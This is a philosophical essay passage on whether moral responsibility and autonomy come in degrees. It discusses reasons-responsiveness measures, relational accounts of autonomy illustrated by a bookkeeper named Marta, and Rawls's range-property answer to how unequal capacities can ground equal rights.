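The demand on reactivity is much weaker, since the mechanism has to react in only one situation. Fischer and Ravizza defend this by claiming that reactivity is "all of a piece", so that a mechanism that can react to one incentive can react to any. This is hard to believe, because a woman who would leave her house if it were on fire may be unable to leave it for a dentist's appointment. Michael McKenna has proposed a somewhat higher minimum of more than one situation.

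### Marcia and Thomas

Suppose Marcia and Thomas each promise to pick you up from the airport, on different days, and each leaves you stranded. Marcia was depressed and couldn't get herself off the couch. Thomas remembered his promise but wanted to watch a film he had already seen many times. Both recognised the promise as a reason to go, and both would have left home to collect a million dollars or escape a fire. So both pass the test and are to blame, but Thomas seems more to blame than Marcia.

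Coates and Swenson explain the difference in three steps:

1. Hold fixed the mechanism behind each failure, which is depressed deliberation in Marcia's case and ordinary selfish deliberation in Thomas's.
2. Consider the possible situations in which the person has a sufficient reason to get up and, using that mechanism, does get up.
3. Find the one most like the actual situation. The more alike the two are, the more reactive the person is, and the more responsible.

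Thomas would have gone if he had felt slightly less lazy or if something duller had been on television. Marcia would have stayed on the couch despite such small changes, and it would have taken something like the fire or the prize to get her to go. People naturally say that going was harder for her. On this account, "harder" just means that the nearest situation in which she goes is further from the actual one.

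The idea of a "nearest" situation comes from David Lewis's work on statements about what would have happened. We can't measure nearness by counting differences, because a brief suspension of gravity matters far more than an extra blade of grass on a lawn. Coates and Swenson say that we have to judge overall similarity. So their measure can at most rank people. It can place Thomas above Marcia, but the claim that he is twice as reactive has no meaning on this measure.

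Their other pair of cases concerns receptivity. Alexandra, who is 14, and Davis, who is 37, each rob a convenience store. Each would have held back if they had noticed the security cameras, and each could easily have noticed them, so they are about equally reactive. Yet Alexandra seems less responsible. Coates and Swenson suggest that she is sensitive to a narrower range of reasons than Davis, and that the pattern of reasons she does recognise makes less sense.

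They admit that this is a simplification. Depression also dulls a person's sense of what is worth doing, and teenagers also have trouble controlling their impulses, so Marcia and Alexandra are probably impaired in both ways. But the account has two scales and no rule for combining them. If Marcia is more receptive than Alexandra but less reactive, we can't use it to work out which of them has more control, just as we couldn't rank A and B from their scores for knowledge and self-control.

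Responsibility also depends on the past. A man who has spent years choosing to think hateful thoughts may no longer recognise any reason to treat people of other races as equals. Coates and Swenson still hold him largely responsible, because he was receptive to such reasons when he made those choices. They would blame a man less if his upbringing had left him unable to recognise those reasons. The two men may have equal control over what they do today, so a difference in blame doesn't always show a difference in agency.

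### What actually caused the action

Measuring control by the nearest situation has a problem. Davis counts as highly reactive because he could easily have noticed the cameras. If the store had no cameras, the nearest situation in which he held back might be much further away. He would then count as less responsible for the same robbery, although nothing about him had changed.

Kaiserman's (2020) *Reasons‐sensitivity and degrees of free will* develops a measure that depends on what actually caused an action. Kaiserman has also argued against measures that depend on what would have happened in other circumstances. In one of his examples, Alan gives in to temptation and eats a slice of cake, not knowing that Becky has poisoned it. Becky very nearly told him, so Alan leaves the cake alone in a situation close to the actual one, but her near-confession doesn't make him any better at resisting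 temptation.

Distance also gives the wrong result for people who are sure of what they want. When Martin Luther refused to recant in 1521, he reportedly said that he could do no other. Only a very different situation would have changed his mind, yet his refusal looks like a model of free action, as Sehon points out in *Teleology and Degrees of Freedom*. To fix this, Kaiserman suggests dividing the distance to the nearest situation in which the person *chooses* to act differently by the distance to the nearest one in which she chooses to *and does*.

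Two smokers can illustrate the ratio, using invented distances. The first is contented and would choose to stop only if her whole outlook changed, at a distance of 10, but if she chose to stop, she would succeed. Her score is the distance at which she chooses to stop divided by the distance at which she succeeds, which is 10/10, or 1. The second could easily have resolved this morning to stop, at a distance of 2, but she would succeed only at a distance of 10, where a doctor has given her a drug that blocks the craving. She scores 2/10, or 0.2. Judged only by the distance at which they stop, the two women are equal. The ratio puts the contented smoker far ahead, which seems right, but dividing distances makes sense only on a ratio scale, and overall similarity gives only their order.

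Michael Moore, a philosopher of law, instead measures how much stronger the agent's desire to choose differently would have had to be for her to do so, and how firm her intention would have had to be for her to carry it out. This avoids the problem in the Becky example, because what Becky nearly said doesn't change how strong a desire Alan would have needed.

Kaiserman objects to Moore's measure with a type of case that Harry Frankfurt made famous in 1969. A neuroscientist is monitoring Alan's brain and will make him choose the cake if he shows a strong desire to refuse it. He shows none, so she does nothing. No extra desire would have changed Alan's choice, so he is wholly unfree on Moore's measure, even though a scientist who merely watches can't reduce his responsibility.

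Coates and Swenson answer such cases by ignoring anything causally isolated from the action. In Kaiserman's hardest version, the back-up is a dormant compulsive disorder in Alan himself. It would have taken over if he had badly wanted to refuse, but it played no part in what he did. Coates and Swenson could ignore the disorder too, since it isn't part of the mechanism Alan acted on. But then the actual causes of the action would determine which possible situations count, which is a large concession to Kaiserman.

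On Kaiserman's own measure, people are responsible for an action to the extent that reasons for it, and the absence of reasons against it, helped cause it. He takes the point about absences from Carolina Sartorio. Suppose Alan and Betty each eat some cake because they want it. Alan would have left it if it had been poisoned, so the absence of poison is a cause of his eating it. Betty has a pathological inability to connect food with anything else she cares about and would have eaten it anyway, so the absence of poison isn't a cause of her eating it, and she is less responsible.

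The same measure applies to good conduct. If a child turns down one marshmallow now to get two later, but would have given in had the marshmallow been a different colour, Kaiserman gives her only partial credit. Moore would give her full credit because she did what she most wanted to do.

Kaiserman says that causation is all-or-nothing but that causal contributions come in degrees, as when two people write unequal shares of a book. Philosophers disagree about whether the causes of a particular event can have degrees. In *Degrees of Token Causality*, Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg argue that they can, drawing on extensive psychological research on how people think about causes. But the fact that people think this way doesn't tell us how much a craving and a reason each contributed to someone smoking a particular cigarette, which we need to know to apply Kaiserman's measure.

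These measures can rank the same two people in opposite orders. Suppose Alan, with his dormant disorder, eats the cake entirely for reasons, while Carol eats hers partly because of a mild craving that bypasses her reasons. Both would rather have kept to their diets. Carol would have refused if her desire to do so had been slightly stronger, whereas no desire would have been enough for Alan, so Carol is freer on Moore's measure. On Kaiserman's, Alan is fully free and Carol only partly. Kaiserman seems to be right about this pair, because Alan's disorder played no part in his eating the cake. But Moore's measure would be the better guide to which of them will find it easier to give up cake.

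### Making sense of addicts

Sehon grades freedom by how far we can make rational sense of what someone does. He asks whether the behaviour suited the person's goal, whether the goal had any value from her point of view, and whether she would have adjusted her behaviour if things had been slightly different. Blushing fails these tests because it usually has no goal. An addict who takes a dose has the goal of satisfying an urge, but taking it makes much less sense than fetching water when thirsty.

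Sehon asked students in a philosophy class how freely someone acts when she lights a cigarette against her best judgement and feels she can't help it. They had five options, from completely free to completely unfree. Of the 18 who answered, 5 chose completely free, 13 chose something in between, and none chose completely unfree. The sample is tiny, and a five-point scale encourages answers in the middle. Still, it would be odd for so many students to choose those answers if they thought of freedom as all-or-nothing.

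On Sehon's view, a willing addict is freer than an unwilling one because her drug use fits her own judgement. But he doesn't think approving of heroin makes someone very free. A woman who has lost her friends, family and job to it is ignoring things she ought to value, and she would probably go on taking it even if she stopped approving. A man who breaks his diet for an excellent fruit tart is much freer. On Kaiserman's view, the woman could be freer than the man if she took heroin wholly for a reason, such as relief from withdrawal, while he ate the tart partly because of a craving.

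If people are free to the degree that they are rational, the stupidity or wrongness of an act might excuse it. Sehon considers a factory owner, Jake, who calmly decides to pollute a river because he cares more about his profits than about the families who fish there. Sehon replies that Jake's conduct fits his beliefs and values well enough for us to call him free, even if he would be more rational with better values. He adds that there may be no single scale of rationality. On this account, Jake is still free, but slightly less free than a man who made the right choice just as calmly.

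### Being ruled by the right reasons

Susan Wolf accepts a version of this result in *Freedom Within Reason* (1990), where she holds that responsibility requires the ability to act "in accordance with the True and the Good". *Responsibility, Freedom, and Reason* (Fischer and Ravizza 1992) explains that she reaches this view by rejecting two others. The first is that people are responsible when they act on their own values. Wolf objects that conditioning or a terrible childhood may have given them those values. The second adds the requirement that nothing outside a person determined what she is like. Wolf thinks this requirement is impossible to meet, and that meeting it would take a power to act against all reasons, which nobody has any reason to want.

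Like Descartes, Wolf thinks that someone who sees clearly what is right and can't help doing it is no less free. She concludes that responsibility is asymmetrical. If you do the right thing for the right reasons, you deserve credit even if you couldn't have done otherwise, but if you do wrong, you are to blame only if you could have done better. Fischer and Ravizza reject this asymmetry. Frankfurt's cases give one reason to reject it, since a murderer who acts on his own seems just as much to blame even if a neuroscientist was standing by to make sure he went through with it.

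The ability Wolf describes can vary, because people appreciate reasons more or less widely, deeply and clearly. She says that how much appreciation is enough depends on why we want to know. The threshold therefore depends on our purposes, but it doesn't follow that a person's degree of ability does too.

Philip Pettit and Michael Smith go further and recommend replacing autonomy with "orthonomy", from the Greek for "right". O'Shea's *Autonomy and Orthonomy* distinguishes two versions of their ideal. In the narrow version, a person's desires follow her conclusions about what to do. In the broad version, those conclusions must themselves respond to good reasons. Pettit and Smith criticize Frankfurt's view that people are free when they act on the desires they want to act on. A man may want to act on his desire to become a missionary, but this second desire could itself be a passing whim or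 the result of pressure from his church. If so, it is unclear why acting on it should amount to governing himself.

John Christman objects that requiring good reasons for autonomy confuses being right with governing oneself. A person who reasons badly still governs herself. If autonomy required correct reasoning, everyone would lose it some of the time, and it would be no more than clear thinking.

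O'Shea replies that the ability to recognise reasons belongs to the self, even though we don't decide what counts as a good reason. Someone who sees that a bridge is unsafe isn't submitting to anybody's will. He points out that Christman also requires some rationality, because Christman denies autonomy to people whose beliefs and desires are manifestly inconsistent. For O'Shea, reasons must also shape a person's feelings and character, so autonomy isn't the same as clear thinking. Someone who always does what is right by suppressing half of herself governs herself only in a limited way.

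This reply works best if autonomy requires the *capacity* to respond to good reasons, but not success on every occasion. A surgeon who gives up medicine to write bad poetry may be making a mistake, but he still chooses autonomously if he could have recognised it as one. This version of the reply also helps with the woman in the cult, whose case was awkward for Hadisi. If the cult has damaged her ability to recognise reasons to leave, she is less autonomous than the surgeon, even if both are wrong about what matters. But we then have to find out whether someone who fails to see a reason could have seen it.

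### Kant's all-or-nothing freedom

Immanuel Kant's theory makes it hard to see how responsibility could have degrees. As *Kant and Degrees of Responsibility* explains, Kant thought that natural causes determine everything we can experience, so that someone who knew enough could predict a person's conduct as exactly as an eclipse. He placed freedom outside space and time, as a power to start a chain of causes without being determined to do so by any natural cause. He called this power "transcendental freedom". Every action is therefore completely determined when viewed as part of nature and completely free when viewed as an exercise of this power. For example, Kant says that a man who tells a malicious lie is "entirely" at fault, even though we can explain the lie by his temperament and circumstances.

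Ordinary judgements allow for degrees of responsibility. If two people each steal a chicken, but somebody had drugged one of them beforehand, the drugged thief is less responsible the more he had lost control. Some people need medication to control what they do, so their freedom seems to come and go, which is hard to reconcile with Kant's view that freedom is outside time. Kant himself wrote in *The Metaphysics of Morals* that we should blame a wrongdoer more if he acted calmly than if he was agitated, because a calm person has smaller obstacles to overcome. But he doesn't explain how natural obstacles could hinder a freedom that no natural cause determines.

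Claudia Blöser suggests a Kantian solution: we regard people as transcendentally free once their observable ability to reason passes a threshold, and praise and blame can then vary with the obstacles they face. *Kant and Degrees of Responsibility* raises two objections. The first is that a man who freely lies is independent of all determining natural causes, so his obstacles should make no difference. That may not follow, because a temptation can make it harder to be honest without determining anyone to lie. The second, more serious objection is that for Kant nothing we observe is evidence of transcendental freedom, so he can't explain why passing the threshold should show that a person has it.

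For Kant, as for the Stoics, freedom has no degrees, but unlike them he thinks ordinary adults are free. Blöser's threshold makes Kantian freedom resemble a range property.

### The addict who sees every reason

Receptivity is part of epistemic capacity, since recognising a reason is a way of knowing something. Reactivity is a separate capacity to act on those reasons, and people can lack it even when they recognise the reasons. Epistemic capacity is therefore not sufficient for responsiveness to reasons.

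Sehon describes an addict who is about to inject a drug that will leave him unfit for work and probably cost him his job that morning. He knows that everything he cares about, apart from the high, counts against taking it, but he would take it despite almost any reason not to. He has less control than someone who knows as much and puts the needle down, just as the doctor who can't stop smoking has less than her colleague. If his reactivity were so weak that no reason would stop him, he would fall below Fischer and Ravizza's minimum and wouldn't be responsible for taking the drug, even though he would recognise just as many reasons.

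A defender of sufficiency might doubt that such people exist, since the craving may hide the reasons from the addict until he has taken the drug. Sehon himself distinguishes what seems rational in the heat of the moment from what seems rational when we are calm, and many relapses probably do involve a temporary loss of receptivity. But receptivity isn't always lost. Coates and Swenson quote the writer Andrew Solomon on a morning during his depression when he couldn't get up to shower. He wept because his inability seemed "so idiotic" to him, and it wouldn't have seemed idiotic if he had seen no reason to shower. Richard Holton and Kent Berridge describe addicts who want a drug while knowing that it will give them neither pleasure nor satisfaction.

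But not every case of intelligence without control is a counterexample. The neurologist Antonio Damasio had a patient called Elliot, who lost some frontal brain tissue when surgeons removed a tumour. Elliot still did well on a wide range of intellectual tests, but he couldn't hold down a job and kept making disastrous decisions. Damasio noticed that Elliot showed almost no emotion, and suspected that this kept him from valuing some options over others. If so, Elliot had also lost some receptivity that the tests didn't measure.

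Addiction also counts against unqualified monotonicity. A pharmacologist addicted to opioids may recognise more reasons against taking them than a patient who easily gives them up after a week.

Receptivity still limits reactivity, because nobody can act on a reason that she doesn't register. If Thomas had forgotten his promise, no amount of willpower would have got him to the airport. But people can register a reason without being able to state it. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn decides not to betray Jim, who has escaped from slavery, although Huck believes that he will go to hell for it. Huck would have given the wrong reasons if asked, but Sehon thinks that his feelings respond to Jim's worth even though his conscious judgement, which his society has formed, does not.

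## Autonomy as a set of capacities and conditions

A person can recognise reasons and act on them while having little say in how her life goes. Moral and political philosophers who write about autonomy ask what makes a person's life her own and when others should leave her decisions alone. Most answer with a list of things she needs, and knowledge is only one of them.

Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, distinguished four uses of the word "autonomy": the capacity to govern oneself, the condition of actually doing so, an ideal of character, and a right to make one's own decisions. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the capacity may be the basis of the rest. A capable woman who lets her mother decide everything has the capacity but doesn't exercise it. The capacity and the condition both vary by degree, and people can be closer to or further from the ideal. Feinberg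 thought the right doesn't vary, since everyone above a minimum of competence holds it in full.

Understanding matters most for the capacity for self-government, because nobody can govern herself without some grasp of her choices. But the condition of self-government, as Feinberg described it, also includes self-control, initiative and integrity, all of which a well-informed person may lack.

### Endorsing one's own desires

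In the 1970s Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin proposed that people govern themselves when they act on desires they want to act on. Frankfurt imagines an addict who wants both to take a drug and to abstain, and who wants to act on the desire to abstain. When he takes the drug anyway, he acts on a desire he rejects. Frankfurt uses the term "second-order volition" for a preference about which desire to act on. He calls a creature that has none a "wanton", because it doesn't care which of its desires it acts on.

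Philosophers call such accounts hierarchical. A single action either passes or fails Frankfurt's test, but we can still ask how much of someone's life passes it. Frankfurt later made wholeheartedness the mark of a settled commitment, but how wholeheartedly someone stands behind her desires would be a strange measure of her autonomy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* mentions Edwina Barvosa-Carter's argument that people of mixed heritage, who inherit conflicting values, often can't avoid ambivalence. A woman who understands two traditions from the inside may be less wholehearted than her cousin who knows only one, but she doesn't necessarily govern herself less.

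Knowledge has a small role in these accounts. To want to act on a desire, you have to be aware of it, but a wanton could know all his desires thoroughly and still not care which of them moved him to act. Dworkin requires the capacity to ask whether to accept or reject the reasons one acts on. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman objects that someone might have this capacity, never use it, and go on acting on traits that she would find unacceptable if she examined them.

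Critics of hierarchical accounts ask what makes a second-order volition the person's own. If she needs a third-order volition to endorse it, she will need a fourth to endorse that, and so on. Frankfurt answers that the series can end when she decides without reservation and sees no reason to deliberate further. But a hypnotist might have given her both the volition and the lack of reservations.

Christman therefore takes account of how people came to be as they are. He imagines a revolutionary who is devoted to her cause only because she was once kidnapped and tortured, which she no longer remembers. On his test, she lacks autonomy in her devotion if she would disown it on learning where it came from. Suppose that two women have this history and have forgotten it. If they remembered, the first would give up the cause in horror, while the second would be shaken but carry on. Only the second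 can be autonomous in her devotion on Christman's test, although both know equally much about themselves and everything else, so sufficiency is false if he is right.

Whittingham, in *Towards a Horizontal Theory of Autonomy*, rejects the idea that one privileged part of the self governs the rest. She thinks autonomy comes in degrees because it depends on how rich and broad a view of the situation a person takes when deciding. This is closer to the epistemic measure claim, since people can't take into account what they don't know about. But they can also fail to consider what they do know, as when an addict who knows he has a child buys drugs instead of the child's dinner.

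### A bookkeeper with nowhere else to go

Marta keeps the books at a fish cannery. It is the only business within fifty miles that needs a bookkeeper, and she can't move because she looks after her father. She knows what her contract says, what her work would earn elsewhere, and that her unpaid overtime is illegal. She can also explain what she wants from life and why she isn't getting it. But if she complained, she would lose her job and then her home. After ten years of working for an owner who laughs at her opinions, she doesn't trust her own judgement. When her figures differ from his, she assumes she has made a mistake and signs his, although hers nearly always turn out to be right.

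Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), describes autonomous people as part authors of their own lives. He thinks autonomy requires suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation, and that a life can be more or less autonomous. Of these three conditions, only the mental abilities are mainly epistemic. Raz illustrates the need for options with a man who has fallen into a pit and has enough food to survive, but can decide only such things as whether to eat now or later. *Autonomy and Options* adds the assumption that nobody pushed or tricked him. The man then has the necessary mental abilities and independence, but he isn't autonomous because he has too few options.

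On Raz's account, Marta falls short mainly in her options. She is much better off than the man in the pit, because she can choose her friends and how to spend her evenings, but at work she must either put up with the owner or lose her home. Whether she also lacks independence depends on what the owner does. If he threatens to sack anyone who complains, he is coercing her, but if the town simply has no other jobs, nobody is coercing her. Her self-distrust is harder to classify. We could count it against her mental abilities, but she reasons and plans perfectly well.

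More options wouldn't necessarily help Marta. According to *Autonomy and Options*, some options draw people away from the life they want. If a betting shop opened opposite the cannery and she couldn't resist going in, she would have one more option and less control over her life. People also need to be able to close off options, for example by marrying. The value of a set of options depends on their number, their variety, how good they are and how good they look to the person. Empowerment, which counts the outcomes she can bring about, would miss most of this.

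Diana Meyers, in *Self, Society, and Personal Choice* (1989), treats autonomy as a competency made up of skills that people use to find out what they are like, decide what they want to become, and act accordingly. Some of these skills are epistemic, such as introspection, memory, imagination and reasoning. Others are not, such as looking after oneself, resisting pressure and sticking to a decision. A person can have more or less of each skill, and may be able to handle single situations well without being able to direct her life as a whole.

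Marta is good at introspection and reasoning but bad at standing by her conclusions. On Meyers's account, her main deficit therefore lies in her response to the owner's mockery, whereas on Raz's it lies in the local job market. Having no alternatives doesn't take away her skills, although it gives her fewer chances to practise them. If she moved to a city full of jobs, her options would improve at once, but she might go on signing other people's figures for years.

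Catriona Mackenzie's account has room for both deficits. In *Relational autonomy*, she distinguishes three things that affect one another but can come apart: self-determination, self-governance and self-authorisation. An analysis of her theory, *Personal autonomy according to Catriona Mackenzie’s relational theory of autonomy*, counts seven conditions along these three axes. Applied to Marta, they come out roughly like this:

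| Axis | Conditions | Marta |
|---|---|---|
| Self-determination | Freedom and opportunities | Low at work, because she can't afford to leave |
| Self-governance | Competence and authenticity | Fairly high, because she understands her situation and her aims are her own |
| Self-authorisation | Being answerable for one's choices, self-trust and self-respect, and recognition from others | Low, because the owner dismisses her judgement and she has come to agree with him |

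Competence is the most clearly epistemic of the seven conditions. How autonomous Marta is depends on the context in which we ask, and the conditions don't combine into a total score for her.

The recognition requirement is more doubtful than the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions runaway slaves who trusted themselves enough to escape, although almost everyone around them denied that they could decide anything for themselves. It also describes a brash teenager who trusts his own judgement far more than he should. Recognition usually helps people trust themselves, and self-trust usually helps them act, but neither guarantees that they will govern themselves well.

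The conditions need not all vary in the same way, either. *A human right to assisted dying?* argues that people can be more or less well informed, and more or less able to use what they learn, but that authenticity has to be a threshold. Someone who maximised authenticity would at best be like Funes, a Jorge Luis Borges character who remembers everything and can barely think as a result.

### Taking on commitments and keeping them

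Killmister (2018), in *Taking the Measure of Autonomy*, offers a different set of dimensions. On her view, beliefs, values and goals commit people to things, as valuing honesty commits you to not lying. Mitchell-Yellin, who reviewed the book, explains how she grades autonomy by these commitments:

- **Self-definition** is greater the better a person's beliefs, values and goals fit together.
- **Self-realisation** is greater the more reliably she intends what she has concluded is best and then does what she intends.
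- **Self-unification** is greater the better her intentions and actions fit her beliefs, values and goals.
- **Self-constitution** is greater the more she takes on commitments at all. Having enough of it is what makes someone an autonomous agent.

All four come in degrees. Knowledge matters most clearly for self-realisation, because a false belief can stop someone from doing what she intends. Self-definition requires beliefs that are consistent but not necessarily true, so someone with consistent false beliefs could still have a high degree of it.

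Marta concludes that she ought to refuse the overtime, but doubts herself and never forms the intention, so she falls short on self-realisation. She values honesty but signs figures that are probably wrong, so she falls short on self-unification. On this account, having no other job matters because it makes her commitments hard to keep, not because it is a deficit in itself.

If Marta stopped caring about honesty and fair pay, she would no longer have these conflicts, but she would also have fewer commitments and so less self-constitution. Killmister finds a similar "double bind" in the contented slave and the wife who always defers to her husband. They live up to their commitments, but those commitments are narrow. If they took on wider ones, those would conflict with the way they live.

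Someone who dropped every commitment would have no conflicts. Killmister says such a person isn't autonomous, because she has almost no self-constitution, but her self-definition would be undamaged. Mitchell-Yellin replies that a person's beliefs and values can't fit together unless she has some, which seems right. He also asks why someone who has given up all her commitments should care that she isn't autonomous, and admits he doesn't know.

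### How well citizens have to know themselves

Liberal political philosophers hold that a government is legitimate only if its people can freely accept the principles by which it rules. Their acceptance would mean little if they weren't autonomous. So if autonomy requires people to know their own motives, legitimacy seems to require self-knowledge that few of them have.

Christman takes this problem seriously because he thinks people know themselves poorly. They tend to credit their successes to themselves and blame their failures on circumstances. In some experiments, researchers artificially induced an emotion in people, who were then wrong about what they felt and why. Reflection can make self-knowledge worse. In Thomas Hardy's novel *Jude the Obscure*, Jude is married but breaks into a cold sweat at the thought of losing his cousin Sue. When he thinks about his feelings, he decides they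 are those of a concerned friend.

Christman argues that whether this undermines legitimacy depends on what gives a state its authority. In the tradition of Thomas Hobbes, the state exists to coordinate people's interests, and it will get the wrong result if people misreport those interests. Christman grants that this kind of liberalism needs citizens who know themselves well. In the tradition of Kant, which he prefers, citizens speak for themselves because a principle is valid for them only if they can embrace it, so they don't have to be the best experts on their own minds.

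He still requires some self-understanding. A citizen mustn't hold plainly contradictory views that she refuses to acknowledge, because then nobody can deliberate with her. She must take responsibility for the positions she defends in public. He also requires that, if she reflected on her values and how she acquired them, she wouldn't feel so alienated from them that she wanted to be rid of them. But she can be wrong about what motivates her.

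This is convincing as an account of what citizens need. Nobody should lose his vote because he thinks he supports low taxes to help the poor when he really supports them to help himself. But the account is less informative about how well people run their lives. Suppose the same man has ended three marriages without noticing that he leaves whenever somebody comes to depend on him. Finding this out could help him govern himself better, but it wouldn't change his standing as a citizen.

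The right to speak for oneself is also worth less to people who don't trust their own judgement. If the town held a hearing on working hours, Marta would have as much right to speak as the owner, but she would probably repeat his opinion.

### Agency that depends on other people

In *Agency*, Sharon Krause (2017) argues that even agency depends on how other people respond. She objects to the common view that agency consists of intentional choice and control over what one does. She thinks it also includes having an effect on the world, which usually requires other people's cooperation. For example, when she steps up to the lectern on the first day of term, her students see that she is trying to begin the course and respond accordingly. If they ignored her, she couldn't begin it.

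As a student, Krause raised money door to door in a wealthy white suburb of Boston. One evening a young black colleague, whom she calls David, came back late to the car collecting them. When the manager said he could at least have run, David answered that people would have thought he had just stolen their television. He knew exactly how people there would see him if he ran, and this knowledge may have saved him from arrest. But knowing this didn't make it safe for him to run to a car, which his white colleagues could do without thinking.

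Krause also thinks people's agency can extend beyond what they intend or control. For example, a man in a meeting may mistakenly think a good idea came from another man when a woman suggested it. Krause wouldn't blame him as she would someone who discriminates on purpose, but she would hold him accountable by asking him to acknowledge the wrong and act differently in future. Hurricanes aren't agents on her view, because they can't respond to norms, or ideas about what ought to happen. She treats this responsiveness as the threshold for agency, but she also says that agency lies on a continuum and that some animals have it to some degree.

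She is right that we can hold people accountable for more than they control, but this may not require a new account of agency. If the man thanks the wrong colleague, he intentionally thanks somebody and thereby accidentally slights the woman, much as someone who turns on a light may alert a burglar. On the standard conception, slighting her is still something he did. Agency in Krause's sense is also more than the capacity to act, since it depends on what others do next. If her students had walked out, she would have failed to begin the course but kept her ability to teach.

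### Less autonomy, or fewer opportunities?

Relational theorists of autonomy, including Mackenzie, stress how much people's ability to govern themselves depends on others. Some claim only that good relationships help people become and remain autonomous. Others claim that being autonomous partly consists in having the right relationships. If that is true, a person can lose autonomy without losing any knowledge, simply because other people change how they treat her.

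Raz's account has a similar consequence. Suppose a second cannery had offered Marta a decent job whenever she wanted it, but burned down last night. She heard about the fire at once, so she understands her situation as well as she did yesterday. However, she has lost her only acceptable alternative, and with it some of her autonomy.

A defender of the epistemic measure claim can reply that Marta has lost an opportunity but no autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's distinction between freedom and autonomy supports this reply, because Marta's wish to leave is as much her own after the fire as before it. Similarly, the prejudices of people in the suburb restricted what David could safely do, but his decision to walk was his own.

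This reply works well for particular desires and decisions but less well for whole lives. *Autonomy and Options* describes someone who deliberates over what she believes are several options and picks the one she thinks best, which was in fact the only one she had. When she finds out, she judges that her choice lacked something important, although her reasons were her own. The paper also describes someone who has exactly the life he wants but no control over whether he has it. His desires may be entirely his own, but it would be odd to call him the author of his life.

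Feinberg's distinction between the capacity and the condition explains much of this disagreement. A pianist in a room without a piano can't play, but she hasn't forgotten how. Similarly, the fire left Marta's capacity for self-government intact but made it harder to exercise. The defender can therefore protect the epistemic measure claim from the fire example by applying it only to the capacity, but then knowledge no longer measures how far people actually govern themselves.

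Marta's self-distrust is a problem even for this narrower claim, because it isn't a lack of opportunity. If the second cannery reopened, she might talk herself out of applying. The defender could say that she is mistaken about how good her judgement is. Some relational accounts also require an autonomous person to recognise a truth about herself, namely that she is other people's moral equal. On those accounts, a wife who thinks her husband has a natural right to command her lacks autonomy partly because she is wrong about her own standing.

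Suppose a friend went through the last ten years' accounts with Marta and showed her that she was right in 48 of her 50 disagreements with the owner. If she then began to rely on her own figures, the defender would have been right that she lacked knowledge. But she might agree that her judgement is better than the owner's and still sign his figures the next time he laughed at hers.

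## Equal rights for people of unequal capacity

Marta is worse than many people at standing by her own judgement, but few would conclude that she has less of a right to run her own life. Feinberg's view that competent people all hold this right in full roughly fits the laws of most democracies. But if people have the right because of a capacity, and some have more of the capacity than others, it isn't obvious why they should all have the right equally. The argument against equal rights goes like this:

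1. People have a right to run their own lives because they have the capacity for autonomy.
2. Some people have more of this capacity than others.
3. If people have a right because of a capacity, those with more of the capacity have more of the right.
4. So some people have more of a right to run their own lives than others.

Having more of a right could mean that it covers more decisions, or that other people need a stronger reason to override it. If the epistemic measure claim were true, a government could apply the conclusion by setting exams and grading people's rights by their marks. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the premises.

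### Looking for something that everyone has equally

To reject the second premise, we need a capacity that people either have or lack. Frankfurt's second-order volitions look promising, since a creature either has a preference about which of its desires to act on or it doesn't. Arneson (1999), in *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?*, tests this idea by imagining two kinds of deer that differ in only one way. One kind, when in heat, feels a passing revulsion at its desire to graze and wills that desire to stop, but this has no further effect. These deer have a second-order volition, but it would be absurd to give them the rights of persons and deny those rights to the others.

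Arneson makes a similar point about the capacity to set oneself goals. A creature that set itself only three goals in its life, each of them to eat lunch, would have this capacity. We care about whether someone can choose sensible goals at a reasonable pace and weigh complicated reasons for and against them, and people differ in how well they do this. Basing equal rights on the capacity to care for others instead of on reason doesn't help either, because people also differ in that capacity, as Floris (2023) points out in *Contingency arbitrariness and the basis of moral equality*.

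Others reject the first premise. We could say that people have equal rights because they are all equally human. But Arneson thinks that if green slime from another planet turned out to reason and plan as we do, we would have to treat it as we treat one another, so belonging to our species can't be what matters. Instead of looking for a shared property, Andrea Sangiovanni provisionally assumes that people are equals and asks what is wrong in cases where someone violates their equality (Galeotti 2018). This is a good way to understand why it is wrong to humiliate someone or treat her like a child. But there is nothing wrong with treating a three-year-old like a child, and it is hard to explain why without mentioning what three-year-olds can't yet do.

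### Points inside a circle

Rawls (1999) rejects the third premise in *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971. He holds that a society owes equal justice to everyone who is capable of having a conception of their own good and a sense of justice, which is a normally effective desire to act on principles of justice. He recognizes that people have these capacities to different degrees, but he requires only a minimum, which he thinks the overwhelming majority of people reach.

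He uses a circle to explain how unequal people can be equal in this respect. In a circle with a radius of 1, one point may lie at the centre and another 0.9 away from it, but both are equally inside the circle. Being inside is a range property because every point within a certain range of distances from the centre has it equally.

Rawls treats any ability beyond the minimum as a natural talent, like a good singing voice. An unusually impartial woman might make an excellent judge, and she may enjoy the benefits of that position as long as the arrangement also helps the worst off. But she has the same right to free speech as everyone else.

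Rawls also thinks the third premise seems plausible because people often assume that rights are meant to produce as much of something as possible, such as satisfaction. If they were, it could make sense to give more liberty to those who would get the most out of it. His own principles don't require maximising anything, so they give no reason to look for differences between people who have reached the minimum.

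The minimum for full rights concerns what someone has the potential to do, so infants have full rights too, although their parents usually exercise those rights for them. Doctors and judges who test whether a patient can make her own decisions are deciding whether she may exercise a right herself, not whether she has it.

### Why ignore differences above the threshold?

Arneson thinks the circle shows only that Rawls's view is coherent. Suppose someone says that being tall is better than being short, that height determines how much people matter, and that everyone over six feet is a first-class citizen. We would want to know why someone six foot six doesn't matter more than someone just over six feet. Being over six feet tall is a range property, but pointing that out doesn't answer the question.

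*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* states the usual complaint about where to draw a threshold, which is that it seems arbitrary to give a status to one being and withhold it from another with only slightly less of the relevant property. Arneson partly answers this by suggesting that the line could be thick, so that beings well above it would clearly be persons, beings well below it would clearly not be, and those in between would have an indeterminate status. But a thick line doesn't explain why differences above it shouldn't count. Someone might claim that the gap between the most perceptive saint and the most brutish villain matters as much as the gap between that villain and a creature that just fails to be a person. Arneson can't find the mistake in this claim and calls the results of his search disappointing.

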